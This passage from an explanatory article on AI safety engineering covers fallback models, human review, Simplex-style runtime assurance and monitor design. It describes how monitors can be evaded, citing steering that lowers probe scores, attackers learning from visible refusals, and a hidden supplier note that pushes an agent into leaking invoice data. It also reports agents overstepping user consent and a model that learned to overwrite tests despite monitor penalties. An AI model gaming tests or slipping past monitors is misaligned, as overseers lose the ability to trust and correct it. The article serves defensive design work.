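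For OpenAI's monitor, d may be well below 0.95 in difficult cases. OpenAI set the fast classifier to catch at least 90% of text about cybersecurity. On deliberately hard examples, the reasoning model caught 88.8% of the risky responses. If the two stages make unrelated mistakes, together they catch about 80%, so even a perfect fallback would leave about a fifth of the harm. The hard examples include attacks that had beaten an earlier version of the monitor, so it should catch a larger share of risky responses in ordinary traffic.

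### Why both models may fail together

Both models in a handover can fail for the same reason, which is called a common-cause failure. One likely source is training, because companies often train their own models on overlapping data with similar methods. An older model from the same company may therefore have learned the same false claim about two drugs. A model from another company may be less likely to repeat the mistake, but it may have been trained on the same websites. Switching to it also means sending the user's conversation to a second business, which a hospital may not allow.

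A fallback model that continues a half-written answer also inherits the errors in it, as the primary model does when the software doesn't backtrack far enough. For example, the primary model may have misread the user's list of medicines and repeated the mistake in its answer. When Goel and colleagues resampled from a corrupted reasoning step, few of the new attempts reached the right answer. A different model that reads the same step may have similar trouble.

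Designers can choose how much of the conversation to hand over:

| What the fallback receives | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the partial answer | A smooth continuation | The fallback may build on the error |
| The conversation without the partial answer | A fresh attempt at the question | The new answer may contradict text that the user has already read |
| The user's messages and trusted records only | Removes everything that the primary model wrote | The fallback may not understand references to earlier answers |

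The middle option suits a buffered answer, because the user hasn't seen the discarded text. If part of the answer is already on the screen, the fallback needs that text in order to correct it. The software could pass the text on as a quotation to check, instead of as the start of the fallback's own answer. For an agent, the software should also pass on the log of completed actions, or the fallback may book the same hall twice.

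None of these options removes a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page that both models must read. The instruction may mislead both, particularly if their developers trained them to resist such instructions in the same way. When a flag points to a particular document, the software can withhold it from the fallback model or pass on only the facts that model needs.

A person trying to misuse the system can also send the same attack to both models. In Anthropic's system, Opus models have their own safeguards, which may block the request again. Overlap between the two sets of safeguards is useful here, since a classifier that detects the attack on Fable will probably detect it on Opus too. But overlap also makes it more likely that both models will block a legitimate request. A security engineer whose request is blocked twice gets no answer, and Anthropic suggests editing the message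 or applying to a verification programme.

### When the fallback isn't there

A fallback model helps only if it can take the request. In Anthropic's system, if that model is overloaded or has reached its usage limit, the software returns the original refusal without waiting, sometimes with the name of a model to try directly. Anthropic therefore advises developers to reserve enough fallback capacity for the number of refusals they expect.

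A fallback model sized for the average number of flagged requests may have too little capacity. Suppose a service handles 1,000 requests a second and its monitor flags 0.5% of them. The fallback receives five requests a second and can handle ten. If a faulty update to the monitor raises the flag rate to 3%, the fallback receives 30 requests a second and 20 of them are refused. Most of these refusals go to people with harmless requests.

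Overload doesn't increase the risk of misuse, because the system then returns a refusal, but it does make the service worse for everyone else. Losing the fallback could be dangerous for someone in distress, so the designers might keep some capacity free for those conversations.

The handover covers only refusals by a classifier. If the primary model is overloaded or breaks down, the calling program receives an error, and the developer has to arrange for another model to take over. The fallback can also be missing because someone forgot to configure it, and one set for a main agent doesn't automatically cover the smaller agents it starts to help with a task. Anthropic's server can't hand over requests submitted in batches, and it offers no handover for Haiku 5.5, so in these cases the developer's own program has to retry.

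These gaps are easy to overlook because the logs record a refusal as a successful response. Anthropic recommends counting refusals and fallback answers separately, and raising an alert when the two numbers diverge. If a service records 500 refusals in an hour but only 350 fallback answers, up to 150 requests went unanswered.

The monitor can fail as well. For agents that take sensitive security actions, OpenAI advises developers to check each tool call before it runs and to "fail closed", which means blocking the call if the check is unavailable. A payment can usually wait a few minutes until the check is available again, but an agent halfway through changing a live database also needs a safe stopping point.

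### Checking the fallback as it runs

Simplex normally requires a baseline controller that engineers have verified in advance, and nobody can verify a language model in that way. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement for machines. Both controllers can be unverified, and the baseline controller can even be wrong, because the decision module checks each plan before the machine relies on it.

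The design always keeps one plan in storage that would keep the machine safe indefinitely. At every step:

1. The advanced controller proposes its next command.
2. The baseline controller writes a complete plan that begins with this command and ends somewhere safe. For a car, the plan might be to make the proposed turn, pull over and stop.
3. The decision module simulates the plan. It accepts the plan only if the machine stays safe throughout and would remain safe if it repeated the last command forever.
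4. If the decision module accepts the plan, the plan replaces the one in storage. If it rejects the plan or runs out of time, the old plan stays.
5. The machine carries out the first command of the stored plan, and the software removes that command from the plan.

When everything works, the stored plan begins with the advanced controller's latest command, so the advanced controller stays in control. If either controller produces something unsafe, the machine continues with the previous plan, which has already passed its check. The advanced controller regains control as soon as a new plan passes.

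The machine starts with a safe plan, and the decision module replaces it only with another safe plan, so every command the machine carries out comes from a safe plan. This safety proof doesn't depend on the quality of either controller, but it does require a decision module that never accepts an unsafe plan, and therefore an accurate model of how the machine moves. Rejecting a safe plan doesn't reduce safety, but a decision module that rejects every plan would make the advanced controller useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also prove that the advanced controller keeps control throughout if its commands always leave a way to stay safe, the baseline controller always finds a safe plan when one exists, and the decision module accepts every safe plan.

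In one simulated test of the design, 12 robots started on the edge of a circle and had to reach the opposite side while staying at least 1.7 units apart. Ten times, the decision module rejected the proposed plan and used the stored one. All the robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

In the other test, F-16s flew toward the centre of a circle, where they would have collided. The baseline controller used neural networks based on a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks gave advice about one other aircraft at a time, so groups of three or more could confuse them. Mehmood and colleagues compared using the networks directly with using them inside the new design, which had to keep the aircraft 1,500 feet apart:

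| Number of aircraft | Closest distance with the networks alone | Closest distance with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

The networks alone kept four aircraft safe but sent them on wide detours. Black-Box Simplex let them fly much closer to their intended routes because it intervened only when the 1,500-foot limit was at risk. When there were 15 aircraft, they ended up circling as if on a roundabout, although nobody had programmed them to.

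Speed could be a problem outside a simulation. The simulator ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, and the system made a decision every two seconds. In two seconds, one processor can simulate about 110 seconds of flight for one aircraft, but only about seven seconds for 15. The check has to follow the aircraft until they are all moving apart, and crossing the circle takes almost two minutes. A real version for 15 aircraft would need faster code or many processors.

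A late check doesn't make the system unsafe, because the machine can still use its stored plan. But Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues warn in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS* that the design is a poor fit if checks run out of time too often, since the machine would keep returning to old plans. They also found a way to combine commands from both controllers in a group of robots, so less performance is lost when the system has to intervene.

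### A version for language models

A chatbot could store a safe ending for its answer in the same way. The first ending is a fixed refusal. The primary model then proposes a sentence, and the fallback model writes an ending to follow it. A checker reads the text already on the screen, the new sentence and the new ending together. If the checker finds the whole answer safe, the software releases the sentence and stores the new ending. If not, or if the check takes too long, the software adds the old ending and stops.

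In the medicines case, suppose the user has read "Both of these drugs are common painkillers", and the stored ending is "I can't tell whether they are safe together for you, so please ask a pharmacist". The primary model then generates "You can take both as long as you eat first". The checker rejects this, so the user sees the stored ending instead. The result reads as a complete answer because the fallback wrote the ending to follow the text the user had already read.

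The checker is the weak point because no program can simulate what a reader will do with medical advice. A language model could do the checking, but it would sometimes accept an unsafe ending, so the proof would no longer hold. Checking could still reduce the risk substantially. Suppose half of the fallback's endings are harmful in flagged cases, and the checker rejects 95% of the harmful endings and 5% of the good ones. About 5% of the endings that pass are then harmful, so q falls from 0.5 to 0.05. With d = 0.95, the bracket in the risk formula falls from 0.525 to about 0.10. This assumes that the checker doesn't share the blind spots of the fallback and the monitor, so a checker trained on the same data might achieve much less.

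The design also needs more computation. If each sentence has 10 tokens and each ending has 30, the two models together generate four tokens for every one that the user would normally read, and the checker has to process the result each time. A version that needs less computation could choose from a few endings that experts wrote in advance. The checker would still have to assess whether the chosen ending fits, because "ask a pharmacist before taking either drug" comes too late for someone who has already said they took both.

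For agents, the check can be more reliable when software can try the plan on a copy. In the earlier database example, the fallback's plan might be a script that restores any records the agent has moved. Before each new batch, the software could run the batch and then the script on a copy of the database. It would allow the real batch only if every customer record ended up intact and in the location the website reads it from. Ordinary code can check both conditions, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote the script. The copy must match the real database closely, and the script must still work if customers change their records in the meantime.

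No copy can show how a customer will react to an email, or whether a bank will agree to reverse a payment. If neither the primary model nor the fallback can produce a plan that software can check, the agent should hold the action until a person has looked at it.

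## Escalating to a person

Calling a person is usually the slowest and most expensive response to a flag, so designers should save it for cases where a person can add something that software can't. Often a person adds authority. If an agent is about to delete files that its user mentioned only vaguely, analyzing the files can't show whether the user agrees, but the user can say. A person may also know something that isn't in any record, such as that the server the agent is about to shut down still runs the payroll. And in some fields, someone has to be accountable for the decision. A pharmacist who approves a drug combination takes professional responsibility for it, which a second language model can't do.

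Anthropic faced the question of authority when it built auto mode for Claude Code, its coding agent. In auto mode, a classifier reviews the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in a test on 52 real actions that went further than the user wanted, the classifier let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For instance, one user's request to clean up a proposed code change did not give the agent permission to overwrite the code's shared history.

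### Before the action, afterwards, or by the user

A reviewer who sees an action before it runs can prevent the harm, but the action has to wait and somebody has to be on duty. A reviewer who sees it the next day is too late to prevent the harm but can still reverse a payment, suspend an account or label the case for retraining the monitor, and can work through a sample instead of every case.

Asking the user requires no staff, and the user has authority over their own files and money. But asking the user offers no protection when they are the source of the danger, as with requests about weapons. It also fails when the user doesn't know enough to answer. In the medicines case, the user asked because they don't know whether the drugs are safe together, so it helps to ask "What else do you take?" but not "Shall I continue?"

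Users also often approve actions they didn't ask for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a pass to an airport lounge. People who had to decide on every action allowed 40% of these unrequested actions. Some of the actions may have been welcome, since 88% of this group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that call, the group allowed 32%.

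Another group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. They saw 11 prompts on average instead of 18, yet they blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the extras. Yan recruited some of this group later than the others, so the comparison isn't fully randomised, but it doesn't support the idea that people judge better simply because they see fewer prompts.

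Some questions should never reach the user because the request is already clear. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) gave small language models requests such as sending the draft addressed to Sam, when there was exactly one such draft. Four of the five models asked which draft more than 80% of the time. An instruction in the prompt increased the burden on a simulated supervisor. Steering the models' activations removed most of the burden. The steering was applied when probes showed that the request was clear and the model was about to ask.

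### How many reviewers it takes

Suppose a service handles ten million requests a day and its monitor flags 0.05% of them. Reviewing all 5,000 flags at three minutes each would take 250 hours, or about 31 eight-hour shifts.

Spread evenly over day and night, this work would keep 10.4 people busy at all times. Eleven could just about keep up, but because flags arrive irregularly, the average wait before anyone starts reading would be about four minutes, according to a standard queueing formula. With 14 people on duty, the wait drops to about 11 seconds, so if users are waiting, it is worth staffing above the average load.

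A confirmation stage can greatly reduce the number of human reviews. The probe in Anthropic's weapons cascade escalated 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier. If those cases went straight to people, the same service would need 550,000 reviews a day, or more than 3,400 shifts.

OpenAI reports a similar reduction for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stay inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent can do only limited damage. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user. A second agent now reviews them and denies seven. In four of those cases Codex finds a safer way to continue, so only three reach the user.

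Confirming flags with a second check lets more unwanted actions through. In Anthropic's test of auto mode, the quick first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding a slower second stage cut this to 0.4% but raised the share of the 52 unwanted actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

Designers can also sort flags by severity and give people only the worst ones before the action. With invented but plausible numbers, the 5,000 flags might divide like this:

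| Kind of flag | Flags per day | Response | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe and hard to undo | 200 | Hold for a person, who takes ten minutes | 33 hours |
| Moderate | 1,000 | Automatic fallback; a person checks one in ten afterwards | 5 hours |
| Minor | 3,800 | Automatic fallback; a person checks one in 100 afterwards | 2 hours |

The total is 40 hours, or five shifts, even though each severe case gets more than three times as long as before. But the cases have to be sorted correctly. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) points out that a rule requiring approval only for large payments also needs a limit on the total paid, because small payments add up. Hospitals have tried sorting their drug alerts into tiers, but the evidence so far shows only that this is feasible at single sites, according to a 2026 review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician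 prescribing patterns*.

### How well people review

Hospitals have long experience of what happens when most alarms are false. Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm in five intensive care units for a month (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). Each bed produced 187 audible alarms a day. Nurse scientists checked 12,671 of the heart rhythm alarms and found that 88.8% were false. Staff who hear this many alarms may stop responding to them, which is known as alarm fatigue.

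Whether clinicians accept an alert seems to depend more on how many alerts they get than on how many patients they see. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied the records of 112 clinicians whose software reminded them about vaccines, tests and other recommended care. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept any given one. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats about the same patient. Seeing more patients made no difference, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline steadily over time. The finding about repeats suggests that a monitor shouldn't send a reviewer the same concern about the same conversation twice. The clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of warnings about drug interactions and allergies, so adding a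 warning may do little to make the medicines chatbot safe.

Automation bias is the related tendency to accept what a machine proposes without checking it properly. A tired clinician dismisses a warning, and a tired programmer approves an agent's request. These are opposite responses, but both let the risky action go ahead.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, so they seem to read at least some of what they're shown.

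To test their attention more directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, since most testers approved the dangerous command even when they were fresh.

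These testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic had an interest in the result. Their results don't show that an engineer guarding a live database would be wrong six times out of seven. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to such systems. Experience may also change how people supervise. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users both turned on automatic approval and interrupted the agent more often.

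### How coding agents pass a blocked action to a person

Both companies now let a model review most requests and bring in the user when the agent gets stuck. Anthropic's *permission modes*, part of the Claude Code documentation, describes the steps in auto mode:

1. The classifier blocks an action and Claude receives the reason, so that it can look for a safer way.
2. The user gets a notification and can open a list of recently blocked actions. Approving one lets Claude try it again.
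3. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user for permission directly. Once the user approves an action, auto mode resumes.

Users can also give permission in conversation, but they have to name what makes the action dangerous. For example, "You can force-push", which means overwriting shared code history, doesn't lift the block unless the user also names the branch. This rule addresses the weakness in the earlier test, where the classifier mistook vague remarks for consent.

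Codex stops sooner, ending the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation. The user can approve one denied action for one retry. The approval doesn't extend to similar actions, and the reviewing agent can still refuse if the policy bars users from overriding that kind of denial.

In March 2026, an unattended Claude Code run ended once it reached the limit. In the current version, the blocked action doesn't run, but Claude keeps working. More tasks will get finished this way, but an agent that keeps trying to do something harmful gets more attempts.

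### While the action waits

A person needs time to understand the situation as well as to decide, and that time varies. In a simulator study of partly automated driving, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people to take back control when there was no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and those who had been reading generally took longer. A reviewer who joins an agent's task at step 40 has much more to catch up on than a driver does, and all of this counts toward the time before the commit point.

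The simplest response in the meantime is to hold the action. Often the system can also make some progress safely. An agent waiting for permission to send an email can finish the draft, and the medicines chatbot can explain what each drug is for while a pharmacist looks at the combination. In Nowaczyk's vehicle example, the software responds to a risk of overheating by reducing the vehicle's power, which it can reverse later, and raising a priority ticket for the operator.

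If no reviewer answers in time, the system must either let the action go ahead or cancel it by default. Suppose reviewers stop 90% of the bad actions they look at, but 30% of requests time out. The system stops 63% of the bad actions if it lets them go ahead at the timeout, and 93% if it cancels them. Cancelling also blocks 30% of the harmless actions that the monitor flagged, which may be a nuisance but is usually easier to put right than a bad action.

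Timeouts are likely to cluster at night and during sudden surges of flags. A surge may come from a faulty monitor or an attack, and an attack could succeed under the first default by keeping the reviewers busy.

As a precaution, Claude Code denies an action if the server returns no verdict from its automatic reviewer. Codex reports timeouts separately from denials and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't show that the action is unsafe. The distinction is useful because it's sensible for the agent to ask again later after a timeout, but to do something else after a denial.

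Cancelling isn't always safe, as in the earlier cases of the half-moved database and the user in distress, and neither is acting on a late approval. If a reviewer takes two hours to approve a deletion, somebody may have added files to the folder by then, so the software should check that nothing relevant has changed before it acts.

### A robot that knows when to ask

So far a monitor or a fixed rule has decided when to call someone. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, derive the decision from a target success rate. In their method, KnowNo, a language model plans a robot's next step. Suppose someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The method then works as follows:

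1. The model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. The software keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose, and the person stops the robot if the right option isn't in the set.

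If the threshold is 0.2 and the model gives the plastic bowl 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.35, both options remain and the robot asks a person. If the model gives them 0.9 and 0.05, only the plastic bowl remains and the robot goes ahead.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, which also sets the abstention thresholds described earlier. The researchers collect 400 scenarios with known answers and record the probability the model gave the right option in each. For a target of 85%, the basic method sets the threshold at the 341st highest of these, so that the right option would have met the threshold in just over 85% of the scenarios. In practice, they use a slightly more cautious threshold to allow for an unlucky sample. For tasks with several steps, they use the lowest probability the right option received at any step, so that the guarantee covers the whole task.

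The robot is guaranteed to complete at least 85% of new tasks drawn from the same mix of scenarios. This holds no matter how poor the model's probabilities are, because the robot asks for help more often when the model is worse. GPT-3.5 needed help in 86% of kitchen scenarios, compared with 67% for Google's PaLM 2.

The guarantee also assumes that the text given to the model describes the objects correctly, that the robot can carry out the chosen step, and that the person answers correctly. The second assumption often failed in the kitchen, where the plan was right in 87% of trials, above the target, but the robot completed the task in only about 76%. If the robot asks for help in 67% of trials and the person chooses wrongly one time in ten, human error alone would lower the guaranteed 85% to about 78%.

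The guarantee also doesn't limit how often the robot asks for help. KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less help than the methods it was compared with. But when a real robot arm used it to sort toy food with a target success rate of 75%, the robot still asked for help at 58% of the steps and in 92% of the trials, so somebody had to stand by almost the whole time. It succeeded in 74% of the trials, compared with 38% without help.

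### What a reviewer needs to see

Reviewers can't judge a request well if the prompt leaves out relevant facts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which coding agents mishandled files, and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these the user had automatic approval turned on, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

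A reviewer may need more than an exact description of one action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note mislead the agent, which copies the full invoice data into a file and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, and nothing in the request reveals the problem.

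They had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of every step | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

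More information was clearly associated with better decisions. The advantage of the last display over the plain log is less certain. The estimated improvement is 8 percentage points, but the true effect could be anything from a 20-point improvement to a 4-point decline.

The last display quotes the user's original restriction word for word and shows the exact action, using the software's records rather than the agent's account. One sentence then connects the earlier steps to the pending one by stating that the attachment contains raw invoice data and that this action would send it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the evidence for that sentence, and the display marks any gaps. Hossain and colleagues deliberately leave out a verdict, so reviewers have to compare the consequence with the restriction themselves.

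*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends that prompts also show whether an action can be undone. In the medicines case, the equivalent is to show the pharmacist which part of the answer is already on the user's screen, along with the doses, the user's other medicines, and how much time is left before the default takes effect.

Even with the best display, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, so a limit that software can enforce, such as a spending cap, should still apply after a person approves a request. The best display also took twice as long to read as the short description. The extra time is manageable for the 200 severe flags in the earlier example, but much less so for all 5,000.

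## How the monitor and the response change each other

A team usually measures a monitor's error rates on text that the primary model wrote without interference. Once the monitor is in use, the responses to its flags change the text and activations it reads next. Over weeks or months, they also change how users phrase their requests, and they change the primary model if the team trains on flagged cases. The original error rates may then no longer hold.

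### Monitoring a steered model

Steering causes the most direct problem because it changes the same activations that a probe reads. If the probe's score is σ(w·h + b) and the software adds αv to the activations h, the value inside σ changes by α(w·v), whether or not the text improves. In the medicines case, the score of 0.86 corresponds to a value of about 1.8 inside σ. If steering lowers that value by 3, the score falls to about 0.23, far below the alarm threshold, even if the model still writes the same dangerous sentence.

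This can happen because a probe may rely on features that accompany bad answers without causing them. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that probes trained without regularisation, a standard way of keeping a fitted model simple, tend to rely on such features. Placing the probe at a later layer doesn't help much because, as *Steering Awareness* (2025) explains, an edit at one layer affects all later computations.

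Steered activations may also be unlike anything in the probe's training data. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, compared steering vectors with the changes that occur naturally when a model switches tasks. The vectors were 77 times as large as the median natural change in one model and 26 times as large in another. A probe's error rate on ordinary activations is a poor guide to its accuracy on activations shifted that far.

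Monitors that read text can be affected too, though less predictably. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026), a language model read Qwen3-8B's written reasoning to find what had influenced its answers. Steering reduced the share of influences the monitor found to 63% on one set of coding tasks, but caused no such drop on a different kind of task.

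Some effects of steering persist after it stops. In *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026), for example, a model kept writing in a new language. The text already written was enough to cause this. When the model was given an opening in that language without any steering, it continued in the language on 11 of 12 prompts. A monitor that checks an answer after a short steering window is therefore still checking text that the steering shaped.

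A team can give the probe cleaner input by running the unsteered model over the same text and scoring its activations. The text will still differ from what the model would have written without steering, so the team should also label a sample of steered answers and measure the probe's misses and false alarms on them.

### Switching back and forth

Suppose the software gives control to the fallback when the score is above 0.80 and returns it to the model otherwise. Scores are noisy, so a conversation whose score is near the threshold will keep crossing it. If noise alone decides which side each score falls on, control changes at about half of the checks. Engineers call this repeated switching chatter, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that it can wear out a machine's moving parts. In a chat, the user would read an answer that switches between the model and the fallback every sentence or two.

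Designers can prevent chatter in several ways. Latching keeps the fallback active until a separate release condition is met. Hysteresis uses two thresholds, so the score must fall well below the one that triggered the fallback before the primary model resumes. A minimum holding time, or dwell time, prevents any return to the primary model for a fixed period. The table applies each rule to the same nine scores, with one check per sentence. P means the primary model writes the next sentence, and F means the fallback does.

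| Rule | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, 0.80 | P | F | P | F | P | P | P | P | P |
| Hysteresis: leave above 0.80, return below 0.60 | P | F | F | F | F | F | P | P | P |
| One threshold, but hold for at least three checks | P | F | F | F | P | P | P | P | P |
| Latch until a person releases it | P | F | F | F | F | F | F | F | F |

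Control changes four times with the single threshold, twice with hysteresis or the holding time, and once with the latch. But if the flag was a false alarm, the user gets five sentences from the fallback with hysteresis instead of two. This raises k, the loss from intervening in a good case, so a team that adds hysteresis may need a higher alarm threshold.

The gap between the thresholds for entering and leaving a level has to be wide compared with the noise in the score. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) describes a monitor that scores agents out of 100, where higher scores mean safer. An agent leaves the "safe" level at 85 and returns to it at 88. It enters the "alert" level below 70 and leaves it at 73. Three points may be too few if the score often moves by five. Below 50, the system stops the agent, and only a person can restart it.

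A gap also guarantees a minimum time between switches if the score changes gradually, as *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves for a class of control systems. If a score can move by at most 0.05 per check, the gap of 0.20 in the table keeps switches at least four checks apart. But scores from language model monitors can jump, as the medicines score did from 0.30 to 0.86, so a designer who wants guaranteed spacing also needs a holding time.

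Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, combine a safety check with a holding time for a delivery robot. The advanced controller may drive if its next command leads to a safe state and

t ≥ t_switch + T,

where t_switch is when the baseline controller took over and T is the holding time. The wait matters because switching between two controllers can make a machine unstable even when each is stable on its own. Similarly, two models might each give sound advice about spacing doses, but an answer that alternates between them could combine the two schedules into a dangerous one.

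The table doesn't account for the fact that once the fallback takes over, the monitor is scoring the fallback's text, so a low score may only mean that the fallback is behaving well. A car that is far from a wall is safe to hand back no matter who drove it there, but a low score on the fallback's text doesn't show what the primary model would write if it regained control.

### Returning control to the primary model

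In the original Simplex design, the advanced controller stayed off until someone re-enabled it. This is safe, but after one false alarm the machine can lose its better controller for the rest of the task. *Neural Simplex Architecture*, by Phan, Grosu and colleagues, adds a rule for returning control to a neural network, and retrains the network while it is not in control.

They propose two rules for returning control to the network. The software can simulate the network's next several commands and return control only if none of them would trigger another switch, or it can wait until the machine is well clear of the switching boundary. Their simulated rover uses the second rule. At full speed, the baseline controller takes over if the network's next command would leave less than 0.41 metres to the nearest obstacle, and the network regains control only when the clearance is at least 0.81 metres.

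While the baseline controller drives, the network keeps proposing commands that the rover doesn't carry out. A simulator works out where each command would have led, and training penalises those that lead to unrecoverable states. The baseline controller took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which allowed about 71,000 training updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without its safety layer in 1,000 runs. Runs with an unrecoverable command fell from 100 before retraining to 8 afterwards, and runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Ordinary training on three million more samples improved the network less.

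A chatbot could adopt the simulation rule by having the primary model write its next sentences in a hidden buffer. The software would return control to the primary model only if the monitor passed several of these sentences in a row. This tests the model that would regain control, but it requires generating text that nobody reads. It also can't show how the primary model will behave after the user's next message.

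Anthropic uses a time limit instead. After a handover, its developer platform sends later requests in that conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour, which Anthropic calls sticky routing. To recognise the conversation, the platform stores a hash, a short code computed from the text, rather than the text itself. The hour is not guaranteed, so developers have to allow for the platform trying the primary model again at any time.

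Sticky routing is meant to avoid paying for an attempt that the classifiers would probably decline again. Waiting an hour doesn't make a conversation safer, since the flagged request is still in it, so safety depends on the classifiers checking the primary model again when it returns. To detect sticky routing, a program has to read the field that names the model, because later answers routed this way lack the marker that shows a handover.

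*TrigReason* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) has a small model do most of the work on a problem and calls a larger one when the small model gets into difficulty, mainly to save time and money. If the small model writes words such as "wait" or "hmm" in three consecutive reasoning steps, the larger model takes over for a fixed number of steps, then returns control to the small model. A takeover of one step was enough for most of the benefit. On a set of competition mathematics problems, accuracy was 23.3% without this trigger and 29.6% with it, although it fired in only 4.7% of steps.

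Returning quickly to the primary model makes sense when one good step can fix the problem, such as an error in a calculation. It makes less sense when the cause remains, as when a user keeps asking for help with an attack or the primary model will reread a misleading document.

### What users learn from the response

Auto GCAS notifies the pilot when it takes over to prevent a crash into the ground and when it gives back control. Hobbs and colleagues describe this kind of transparency as a source of trust. The designers can tell pilots everything because pilots also want to avoid a crash. But some users of a language model want what the monitor blocks, and they can learn from a visible refusal that an attempt failed and that they should try another.

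As these users adapt, the monitor's measured detection rate goes out of date. They abandon the requests it catches and keep those it misses, so it catches a smaller share of the attacks that remain. Harmless users may also leave, such as a security engineer who takes their questions to another product after repeated false alarms. The share of flags that are correct can therefore change even if the monitor stays the same.

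Hiding the response to a flag gives attackers less to learn from, but it also keeps honest users from recognising a false alarm, which was a central complaint about the hidden steering in Fable 5. A reasonable compromise is to tell users that the system intervened and give the general reason, without the score or the threshold, as Anthropic does with its refusal categories. Honest users rarely need the score, and showing it would let attackers see whether each new attempt came closer to evading the monitor.

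Anthropic also charges for some refusals, to discourage large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. Developers pay when the classifiers refuse a request before any output in one of three categories: biology, help with building competing models, or extraction of private reasoning. Anthropic chose these categories because it measures few false alarms in them. Early refusals about cybersecurity are free, so security engineers don't pay for the monitor's mistakes. Refused requests in every category count toward the developer's usage limits.

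The developer pays only for the text they sent, since the model wrote nothing. This charge hardly matters to someone who tries six versions of a question, but it adds up for a program that sends 100,000. A system can also treat repeated flags as evidence about the account, as OpenAI does when it reroutes all of an account's requests.

### Training on flagged cases

If a team collects flagged answers and trains the primary model to avoid them, the number of flags will probably fall. The model may be giving fewer bad answers, or the monitor may be missing more of them. Suppose that before training, 1,000 of every 100,000 answers are bad and the monitor flags 900 of them. After training, it flags 300 per 100,000. Ignoring false alarms, there could now be about 333 bad answers, with the monitor still catching 90% of them, or there could still be 1,000, with the monitor catching only 30%.

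The team can tell the difference by having people label a random sample of the answers that the monitor did not flag. In a sample of 1,000, they would expect about seven bad answers if the monitor has stopped working, and most likely none if the model has improved.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) shows how easily a monitor can stop working. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems where it could earn full marks by overwriting the tests. They penalised it whenever a probe or a language model judge flagged an answer, but in most runs it still learned to cheat.

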